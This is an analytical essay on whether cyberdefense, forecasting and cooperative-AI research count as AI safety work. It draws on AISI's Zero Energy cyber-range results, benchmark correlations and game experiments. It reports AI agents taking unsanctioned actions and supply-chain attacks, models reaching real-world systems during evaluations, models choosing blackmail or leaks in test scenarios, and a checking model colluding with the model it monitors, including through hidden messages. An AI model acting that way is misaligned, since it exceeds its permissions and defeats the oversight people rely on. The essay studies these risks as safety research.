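Some cyberdefense research protects AI models and the software that runs them. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The attackers exploited a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. They stole login credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals want the same things from any powerful server, so much of this danger would have existed on other machines without AI. Theft of a dangerous model's weights is different, because the harm depends on what the model can do.

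AI can be the source of a threat when a person attacks with it or when it does something nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw the second kind of threat during a routine evaluation in 2026, when an agent took unsanctioned actions involving the developer platform GitHub. AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the model provider's cyber safeguards, so it had not escaped. AISI also reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

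When people use AI to reduce a danger unrelated to AI, it is only a tool. For example, AISI staff spent two weeks using several advanced models to search a test copy of their research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker could have exploited that error without AI, and a patient human auditor could have found it.

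The auditor shows why using AI as a tool does not make a project specific to AI risk. If AISI had hired people to do the search, it would have been slower and probably more expensive, but it would have addressed the same danger. A project can also address AI risk without using AI, as when a locked server room protects a dangerous model.

This matters for the 2021 scheme, which classifies most systemic safety work by its tool. In the 2022 post, the names "ML for Cyberdefense" and "ML for Improving Epistemics" (work on forecasting and leaders' decisions) both start with the technique. It isn't clear from either name whether the danger comes from AI, so a reader has to examine each strand project by project.

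### Cyberdefense and the Zero Energy tests

AI models became much more capable of cyberattacks during 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a practice network that testers can attack without harming anyone).

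Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

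Each model started on a computer with common hacking tools and access to the network, but without a login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. AISI gave it that objective and no further help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of successful runs:

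| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known tricks, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

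Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. But Zorz notes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

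Even with these conditions, the results weaken the premise that the danger would exist without AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), explains why the cost of an attack matters so much. Skilled hackers are scarce, so criminals have had to choose between careful attacks on a few valuable targets and crude automated attacks on many. Less valuable targets have relied on not being worth a skilled hacker's time to protect them from careful attacks.

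A profit-seeking attacker's choice is roughly to go ahead if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success. If a human team would charge $20,000, the target must be worth more than $2 million. If an AI agent costs $168, the target need only be worth $16,800, which would include a great many small businesses. The example is only illustrative, because $168 is the cost of using a model against a network that nobody was actively defending. But AI would have to be far more expensive than that before the old protection returned. An attack on a small business that no human expert would have bothered with is a danger that exists because of AI, even if the method is old.

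Signs of this have appeared outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are using agent software that security testers built to find flaws in their clients' systems. It searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

However, the same officials give the critics some support. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was "new or novel", and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. After the Zero Energy results, it also gave general advice that security staff were already giving before language models existed. It told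 organizations to expose less to the internet and to install patches faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

AI has changed the size of the danger from cyberattacks more than it has changed the defenses against them. If specificity is measured proportionally, almost all cyberdefense has become more specific to AI risk, including password managers and staff training. A critic could reasonably call this result absurd, since no research field can include every measure that becomes more useful as AI spreads.

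Where AI only enlarges an old danger, defensive research should count as specific to AI to the extent that AI attackers change what defenders have to do. The same distinction applies to sea walls, which coastal towns built long before the climate began to warm. A wall of the traditional height is ordinary flood protection even if it now holds back some extra water, but engineers who work out how much higher it must be because of warming are doing climate work. In cyberdefense, advice to install patches isn't specific to AI, but research on how to install them safely within hours, because AI now finds flaws that quickly, probably is.

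Some detection research is also specific to AI. The NCSC considers today's attacking agents "noisy" and therefore easy to notice, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Research on recognizing a stealthy agent by the way it explores a network would be pointless if all intruders were human. Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders train their own attacking agents, confine them to audited ranges and use the results to build agents that can only defend. This is plainly a response to AI attackers, but it conflicts with the 2022 post, in which Hendrycks limited the strand to clearly defensive work such as detectors and excluded automated tools for breaking in.

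The Zero Energy results are good evidence of a threat from AI, but they are rather weak evidence for any particular defense. They do not show whether detection of this kind would work, because nobody was responding to alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders.

Hendrycks's case for cyberdefense in the 2022 post also bears on the criticism that better security in general isn't useful. He argued that cyberattacks would be one of the fastest ways for a superintelligent system to affect the world, which is a reason for cyberdefense that doesn't depend on war between great powers. If so, securing any computer makes it harder for a misaligned system to take over. Zero Energy supports the assumption that a model can break into a protected network without human help. But the network followed many recommended practices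 and was still breached, so ordinary good practice may do little against the systems that worry existential safety researchers most. Those researchers have more reason to support defenses built for highly capable AI attackers than to support better security everywhere.

Ordinary security weaknesses still matter for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. General security measures would have stopped many of these intrusions, even though no human had set out to break in.

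### Forecasting the world and forecasting AI

The objection applies more strongly to forecasting research, because its original aim was geopolitical. In the 2022 post, Hendrycks hoped for systems that would eventually forecast geopolitical events better than any person, and he described current research as building tests for such forecasts. His examples of crises in which leaders needed to make the right decisions were the Cuban Missile Crisis and COVID-19. AI did not cause either crisis and would only have been a tool for managing it.

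He did offer some reasons that concern AI. Better forecasts could help governments regulate it. They could also keep a developer from releasing an AI system too hastily because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead, a mistake that could happen only in a world with AI developers. But a system that forecasts wars and elections wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake. Someone would have to ask the forecasting system about the rival's progress and have grounds for trusting the answer.

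Forecasts of AI capabilities address dangers from AI directly. AISI uses time horizons, which measure the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 80 percent reliability succeeds on 80 percent of tasks that take an expert two hours. The measure is inexact, since models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people and easily complete others that people find hard, but it shows a trend.

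The growth of AI cyber capability has been difficult to predict. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Time horizons grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the November rate and about 5.9-fold at the February rate. An organization that used the November estimate to plan its defenses a year ahead would therefore have prepared for models with about half the time horizon that the February estimate implied.

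Forecasts of AI incidents are also specific to AI, because the events they predict cannot happen without it. A forecaster could estimate how many companies will report next year that a model under test reached an outside system, or how likely a cheap, freely available model is to match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy by a given date. Testers and defenders could use good estimates to decide what to prepare for.

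The forecasting most specific to AI risk does not require machine learning. AISI's estimates come from fitting a trend to test results, which a person can do with a spreadsheet. This forecasting therefore overlaps only a little with the strand as Hendrycks first described it, in which machine learning systems forecast world politics.

Better forecasting methods may help with every subject to some extent, including AI, as a defender might argue, but they may not carry over well. Hendrycks recorded the criticism that tests of geopolitical forecasters would need decades of historical data to show whether they can anticipate rare disasters. Such data exist for wars and epidemics but not for AI agents that break into networks. AI forecasters have to work with short data series and with tests that soon become too easy for new models. Research on how to forecast under those conditions has a good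 claim to be AI safety work, whereas a general improvement in forecasting elections would be just as useful to someone who never thought about AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, similarly says that improving institutions matters but is not AI research.

### Cooperation failures among AI agents

The objection is weakest against cooperation research that studies AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers agree to keep prices high.

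As defined, none of these failures is specific to AI. People bump into each other in doorways, countries fight, and companies form cartels. Hammond and colleagues write that the conditions that lead to such failures, including private information and an inability to make credible promises, "are not specific to AI systems". But they add that AI systems differ enough from people and corporations to produce different dangers and call for different solutions.

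*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers risks that are new, much harder or different in kind when there are many AI agents rather than one. This criterion doesn't settle the objection, which calls for comparing groups of AI agents with groups of people.

Miscoordination is only partly specific to AI. Human drivers who have never met can usually merge onto a busy road because they share habits and can guess what another person will do. Two self-driving systems from different companies, however, may have learned incompatible habits. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of driving agents that fail to coordinate when they haven't practiced together. Collisions are an old danger, but training human drivers won't prevent this kind, because the fault lies in what the systems learned.

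Copying makes such failures worse in a way that has no close human parallel. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. When one human driver misreads an unusual junction, other drivers may still get it right, but identical copies of a driving model are likely to make the same mistake there, so the failure can be repeated thousands of times.

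Conflict has the closest human counterpart. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner won't prevent a conflict if the owners' interests diverge, so some of the danger comes from the owners. If two countries send AI systems to contest a border, the quarrel would have existed without the systems. The way the quarrel unfolds is peculiar to AI. Software agents might be able to inspect one another's code, for instance, which could make their promises and threats far more credible than a diplomat's. An agent irreversibly committed to retaliating might deter an opponent, or it might retaliate by mistake with nobody able to stop it. Research on those mechanisms is specific to AI, unlike research on why countries quarrel over borders.

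The clearest case of a failure that could not exist without AI is a form of collusion. Several proposals for keeping advanced systems safe use one AI to check another, for example by having a trusted model review a more capable model's work. The check is worthless if the two collude, a problem Hammond and colleagues list among the implications of their work for AI safety. Their examples of collusion also include steganography, in which agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. People have long hidden messages too, but here the colluders are the safety measure and the system it is supposed to restrain, and economists would not have studied that problem if nobody had built such systems.

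Collusion in markets is an old problem that AI could make harder to detect. Competition authorities often catch cartels by finding evidence of an agreement, but pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without exchanging any messages, which would leave no agreement to find. Preventing this familiar harm to customers would take new methods, so research on them counts as a response to AI risk, just as raising a sea wall because of warming counts as a response to climate change.

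The strength of cooperative AI's claim to be safety work depends on AI agents being among the parties. When researchers use machine learning to help people cooperate, as the 2021 agenda first suggested, AI is again only a tool. Much of cooperative AI's theory also comes from the study of human bargaining, but that doesn't count against it if safety fields are defined by the dangers they address rather than their methods.

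### The comparison with robustness and interpretability

Defenders can reply that the objection would also exclude robustness and interpretability research, which are well-established parts of AI safety but aren't specific to catastrophic AI risk. Carmakers need vision systems that work in fog, and a bank may want to know why its model refused a loan. Hendrycks noted in the 2022 post that adversarial robustness was already familiar to machine learning researchers generally, and that Tesla was using enormous amounts of driving data to make its systems more reliable. If such work counts as AI safety despite its ordinary uses, it seems unfair to exclude an intrusion detector because hospitals also want one.

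A project can have ordinary uses and still count as AI safety work. For example, protecting a model's weights also protects its developer's trade secrets, but that doesn't make theft of the model any less dangerous.

But the reply uses "specific" in a different sense from the argument, whose premises concern dangers that exist because of AI, whether or not they are catastrophic. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a billboard is dangerous because of its AI system, and so is a loan model that relies on a customer's postcode. These dangers would not exist without AI, whereas a human could still break into a hospital's network. Robustness and interpretability research can therefore be specific to AI without any special connection to catastrophe, while a detector designed for human intruders is not specific to AI.

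The reply is stronger against a critic who uses "AI safety" to mean existential safety and rejects general cyberdefense because it does little to prevent extinction. That critic has to apply the same standard to research that makes image classifiers work in fog. Hendrycks expected future threats to robustness to be broader than the attacks researchers usually studied in 2022, so defenses that work against those attacks might not work against future threats. He also reported the criticism that people treat interpretability as the answer to any problem they don't yet know how to solve.

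A consistent critic can accept the comparison and doubt much of the robustness and interpretability work too. The critic would then count less research as AI safety, and the comparison would still give no reason to think that an election forecaster or a hospital's intrusion detector reduces the risk of extinction from AI.

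## Whether the work adds safety beyond general AI progress

A project can address a danger that exists only because of AI and still add little safety, because the next generation of models might have reduced that danger anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore think safety research should improve safety more than general progress in AI capabilities would by default.

### The default-progress test

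Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with three models on a graph of general capability against a safety score. Model A is the starting point. Model B is as capable as A but safer, and model C is both safer and more capable. B is a clear improvement. C may or may not be, because a more capable model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage if it has a bad goal or a malicious user.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose safety scores normally rise by 0.8 points for every point of capability.

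| Model | Capability | Safety score | Score expected from capability alone | Gain beyond default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

B and C have the same safety score, but the researchers who built C achieved only the safety gain that ten more points of capability would have produced without their work.

Those ten points are a capabilities externality, an increase in general capability as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. Truthfulness research often produces one. Developers can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest. Every AI developer already works on accuracy, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

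Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many safety problems can be studied without such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities, since that area already gets plenty of attention.

The test consists of two questions that Hendrycks asked separately about each strand in the 2022 post: how much would general AI progress help with the problem, and how much would work on the problem help general AI progress? The answers can differ. For example, a program that sorts security alerts may have no capabilities externality because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, but become redundant a year later when an ordinary model sorts alerts just as well.

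### Correlations between safety and capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into a measurement, an idea contributed by Hendrycks, a coauthor. The title is their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most among the models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. The correlation ranges from −100 percent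 for opposite rankings to 100 percent for identical ones.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 percent low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

None of the following results measures one of the three strands directly, but they are the closest.

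| Strand | Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Brier score on exam questions | Probabilities close to the correct answers | 95.5% with accuracy |
| Forecasting | Calibration error on exam questions | Confidence that matches the rate of correct answers | 20.1% with accuracy |
| Cyberdefense | WMDP, cybersecurity part | Little knowledge that would help an attacker | −86.0% with capability |
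| Cooperation | MACHIAVELLI | Little harmful behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% with capability |

A high positive correlation between a benchmark score and general capabilities suggests that general progress will raise the score without any safety research, while a negative correlation suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve. Based on these figures, safety researchers have more to add on cyberattacks and on how agents treat others than on accurate prediction.

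The method counts equally against some alignment research. Two benchmarks that measure whether people, or models standing in for them, prefer a model's answers had correlations of 78.7 and 62.1 percent with capability. A critic who dismisses forecasting because it improves as AI becomes more capable would have to dismiss much of this alignment research too. Many alignment researchers could accept that, because they worry about hidden goals that such benchmarks don't detect.

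A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular technique affects one model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration techniques on a single model, even though it mostly reflects accuracy when the models differ. But they argue that rules requiring researchers to hold the model fixed have been weak in practice, because switching to a better model is an easier way to raise a popular score.

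Two papers from 2026 broadly support the concern but make the coefficients look less secure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. One widely reported measure of bias followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability did not explain this. Benchmarks graded by a language model also resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did.

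Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on the metric used to score it. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Across 20 models, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 for a metric that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records correctly recognized. The second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, which shows how much these figures can change as models are added. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their figures are best treated as rough estimates.

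### Forecasting

Forecasting has the most direct evidence, because ForecastBench has tested many models on real events. The benchmark asks about events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. It uses the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

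*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. On 200 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 (lower is better), the public's scored 0.121 and the best model scored 0.122. The model had also seen human crowd predictions on some of the questions.

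Models that were more capable in general were also better forecasters. A model's Brier score had a correlation of −0.68 with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, and −0.67 with its training compute. The Arena rating therefore accounted for a little under half of the variation in forecasting accuracy.

The gap has since nearly closed. In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 on a version of the score that adjusts for question difficulty. They expected parity around November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

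Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute was comparing new systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The objection doesn't apply to the forecasting site Metaculus, where professionals and bots compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of bots against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

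| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from forecasting research. The leading systems are specialized. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, asks several models for forecasts and has another model combine them. But Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If so, a team that builds a specialized forecaster gives a government better predictions about six months sooner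 than ordinary models would. That could matter a great deal during a crisis, but it is a modest benefit for a research program.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also attributes much of the change to general AI progress. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models were the right tool for forecasting. He changed his mind partly because they could now solve open mathematical problems.

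In 2022, Hendrycks recorded the criticism that "the essence of intelligence is prediction." If that is true, research on forecasting will be hard to separate from research on making AI more intelligent. He countered that forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related in people. The relation looks closer in language models, and Bastani and colleagues call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence".

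The evidence supports only part of the criticism, suggesting that general progress improves forecasting but not that forecasting research improves models in general. A system like Cassi's is mostly built around existing models, so improving its search queries probably doesn't make those models more intelligent. Training a model on forecasts carries more risk of improving its general capabilities. Karger and colleagues released their forecasts partly so that others could train models on them, and hoped for systems "better suited for general reasoning". That improvement would be a capabilities externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. Hendrycks wrote that people should discourage forecasting work if it turned out to contribute to general capabilities.

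Some forecasting research could still pass the test. Calibration is a good candidate because its correlation with accuracy was low. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, one forecaster might say 30 percent every day. Another might say 90 percent on a quarter of days and 10 percent on the rest, with rain falling as often as those numbers imply. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09, because the second forecaster knows more about the weather. A falling Brier score can therefore come entirely from greater knowledge, which general AI progress supplies. It can also come from copying other forecasts. When GPT-4.5 received market forecasts along with the questions, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

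Alexander names conditional forecasts as another open problem. A leader deciding whether to restrict chip exports needs to know how likely a conflict would be under each policy. Researchers can't easily check such forecasts, because only one of the policies takes effect. General models may eventually make good conditional forecasts too, but leaders would still need a way to know when to trust them.

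### Cyberdefense

In 2022, Hendrycks described cyberdefense as an application of machine learning that might not need fundamental research, and expected it to benefit as models got better at reasoning and reading long programs. That has largely happened. The models that broke into the Zero Energy range were general-purpose, as were those that AISI's staff used to find errors in their own platform. Developers may also have trained these models on security tasks, but a research team that builds a separate tool for finding vulnerabilities now has to outperform models that anyone can rent.

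Attackers can use the same AI models as defenders, and finding a vulnerability doesn't make anyone safer until somebody fixes it. Cybersecurity may therefore get worse by default as AI improves. Suppose better models increase the number of flaws that attackers find each month from 100 to 300, and the number that defenders fix in time from 80 to 200. Defenders would fix more than twice as many flaws, but the number left open to attack each month would rise from 20 to 100. Research that kept that number at 20 would make people much safer than the default, even though the number wouldn't fall.

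General AI progress helps least with the work between finding a software flaw and removing it from every machine that has it. For example, a model may find a flaw in an infusion pump that a hospital bought from a company that no longer exists, and write a patch within minutes. The hospital then has to confirm that the patch removes the flaw and doesn't alter the dose, and install it on a device that was never designed for updates, all while patients are using the other pumps. Volunteers who maintain software libraries alone have a similar problem, because a large number of flaw reports is of little use to someone who has no time to check them.

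Better models will help with some of this work, especially testing, but they alone won't identify which hospitals own the pump or lead anyone to take one out of service. Research on verifying patches quickly, installing them safely and getting them to neglected software is therefore more likely to add safety beyond general AI progress than another program for finding flaws.

Using an existing model to examine network traffic for attacks has smaller capabilities externalities than training a model to write patches, because it changes the model little or not at all. Learning to write patches makes a model a better programmer, and so more useful for almost everything, including attacks. Hendrycks expected much of the cyberdefense work to be engineering that uses existing models. But some of the defensive work with the strongest case for adding safety beyond general AI progress, such as keeping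 an inventory of old medical devices, is not machine learning research, so the 2021 definition of AI safety would not cover it.

### Cooperation

It is unclear whether general AI progress will also make AI systems more cooperative. Ren and colleagues distrust the intuitive argument that more intelligent AI systems will be more cooperative because more intelligent people tend to be. Hendrycks thought that agents able to plan far ahead might have more reason to cooperate, but added that powerful people often prefer to dominate.

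Experiments give some support to the pessimistic view. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all the players. Whatever the others do, a player ends with more by keeping the points. If all four players contribute, for example, each ends with 200 points, but a player who keeps the points while the other three contribute ends with 250. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 percent.

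O1, the more capable model, understood the game and worked out what was best for itself. Both models are now old, and one simple game is weak evidence of how agents would behave in long business relationships. But the result shows that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more cooperation.

The MACHIAVELLI result fits this pattern, since models can evidently become better at recognizing considerate behavior without becoming more considerate. Ren and colleagues found that models' knowledge of ethics had an 82.2 percent correlation with capability, but more capable models behaved somewhat worse in the adventure games.

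In newer work on a related kind of behavior, Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the correlation between general knowledge and avoiding such behavior was −0.44, so models that knew more tended to behave worse. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the test to 40 models, and it was close to zero among the 19 added models. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on which company had made them. Wang and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, but it would fit with good conduct depending more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is.

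Research on cooperative dispositions has a good chance of improving safety in ways that general AI progress would not, but research on cooperative skill is less likely to. Hendrycks warned that some approaches would only make agents better at playing games, including cooperative ones. An agent trained to win at negotiation gets better at planning and at predicting other people, which are general capabilities. Hendrycks therefore recommended giving agents an intrinsic disposition to cooperate.

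Skill at cooperating has another side effect, which is that it may also be skill at colluding. Consider two shops that can each charge a high or a low price:

| | Shop B charges a low price | Shop B charges a high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges a low price** | A earns 2, B earns 2 | A earns 7, B earns 0 |
| **Shop A charges a high price** | A earns 0, B earns 7 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

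Two shops can each earn more by charging a low price, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both charged a high one. Two farmers who share a pasture can face exactly the same payoffs when deciding whether to graze fewer cows. To reach the better outcome, both pairs have to recognize their shared interest, make promises that the other side believes, and notice when someone breaks them. We call this cooperation between the farmers but collusion between the shops, because the shops' customers pay more as a result. The payoffs leave out the customers' losses, so an agent trained only on these payoffs has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

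Some critics conclude that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. Hendrycks replied that research on honesty would discourage collusion, and he also recommended a disposition to help strangers.

A disposition to help strangers works fairly well for the shops, since an agent that cares about strangers would care about the customers. It works less well when one AI system is supposed to check another, because the checking system may see the suspect system as another stranger in need of help. A helpful agent would also need some sense of whom it is working for and who would be harmed. Experimenters could test for this by adding a third party to their games and reporting that party's losses along with the players' gains. A method that increased cooperation among the players while harming the third party would then count as a failure.

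### What a pass or a failure settles

If general AI progress would have delivered much of a project's benefit anyway, the project is usually worth less than it seems. Getting better forecasts or faster patches six months earlier could still be valuable if the most dangerous period is short and close, but nearly worthless if the danger is decades away.

Whether a project that adds no safety beyond general AI progress still counts as AI safety work depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues propose defining the field by research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements", which would exclude such a project. The Safety Conception would include it if it aims to reduce harm from AI, even if a better model makes it redundant. Similarly, a laboratory that loses a race to develop a vaccine has still done medical research.

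Under Ren and colleagues' definition, whether research counts as safety work also depends on the state of technology. They found that some older robustness benchmarks may once have measured something distinct but had become almost indistinguishable from general performance. Research on those problems would have stopped counting as safety work as models improved, even if the research itself hadn't changed. This is an odd way to define a field, though it may be a sensible way to choose which problems to work on next.

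Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If someone assigned models safety scores by rolling dice, the scores would have almost no correlation with capability, but raising them would make nobody safer.

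## The objection that industry and governments already pay for it

Organizations worldwide will spend about $250 billion on information security in 2026. Critics argue that a grant from an AI safety funder makes little difference next to such a sum, so the funder should leave cyberdefense to industry and governments. Forecasting also has rich customers, including investors and intelligence agencies. Far fewer people pay for research on cooperation among AI agents.

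### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little work it already receives, relative to what it could absorb, and tractability is how much progress more work would make. A common cancer, for example, is an important problem, but one more chemist may add little if every drug company already has a team working on it.

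The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt defined these factors so that they multiply to give what a funder wants to know:

Good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. On this definition, neglectedness depends only on existing spending. An extra dollar increases a $1 million budget by one millionth and a $1 billion budget by one billionth.

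Few people have the data to fill in this formula, so they usually give rough scores instead. In the 2022 post, Hendrycks rated each strand out of three:

| Strand | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Forecasting and epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

He considered cyberdefense important because it can keep powerful systems away from reckless people, although those people might develop such systems themselves. He considered it tractable because it applies existing machine learning methods. He thought better forecasts and decisions would be useful but would not solve any fundamental problem in AI safety, and that forecasting was fairly far beyond the models of 2022. He scored cooperative AI highest for importance because it is the strand aimed most directly at existential risk, and lowest for tractability because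 experiments with several agents that make long sequences of decisions were especially difficult.

All three strands got the top score for neglectedness. Cooperative AI got it because few researchers worked on it, and forecasting because "few care about superforecasting, let alone ML for forecasting." For cyberdefense, Hendrycks wrote only that a lack of computing power was holding security researchers back. That is weak evidence of neglect, because a crowded field can also be short of computing power.

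The post was stricter about interpretability, which scored one out of three for neglectedness because it had a large community and many funders. Hendrycks also recorded a criticism that the area had little to show for several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency. If DARPA funding on that scale counts against interpretability, it should count against cyberdefense too.

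### How much an extra dollar adds

Suppose that every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Going from $200 million to $400 million then achieves as much as going from $200 billion to $400 billion, and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing spending. The following figures are illustrative and assume that all the fields are equally important and tractable:

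| Field | Existing spending per year | Good done by an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison field | $200 million | 1 |
| Niche within cyberdefense | $500 million | 2/5 |
| General security | $200 billion | 1/1,000 |

A funder would have to spend $2.5 million in the niche or $1 billion on general security to do as much good as $1 million does in the comparison field.

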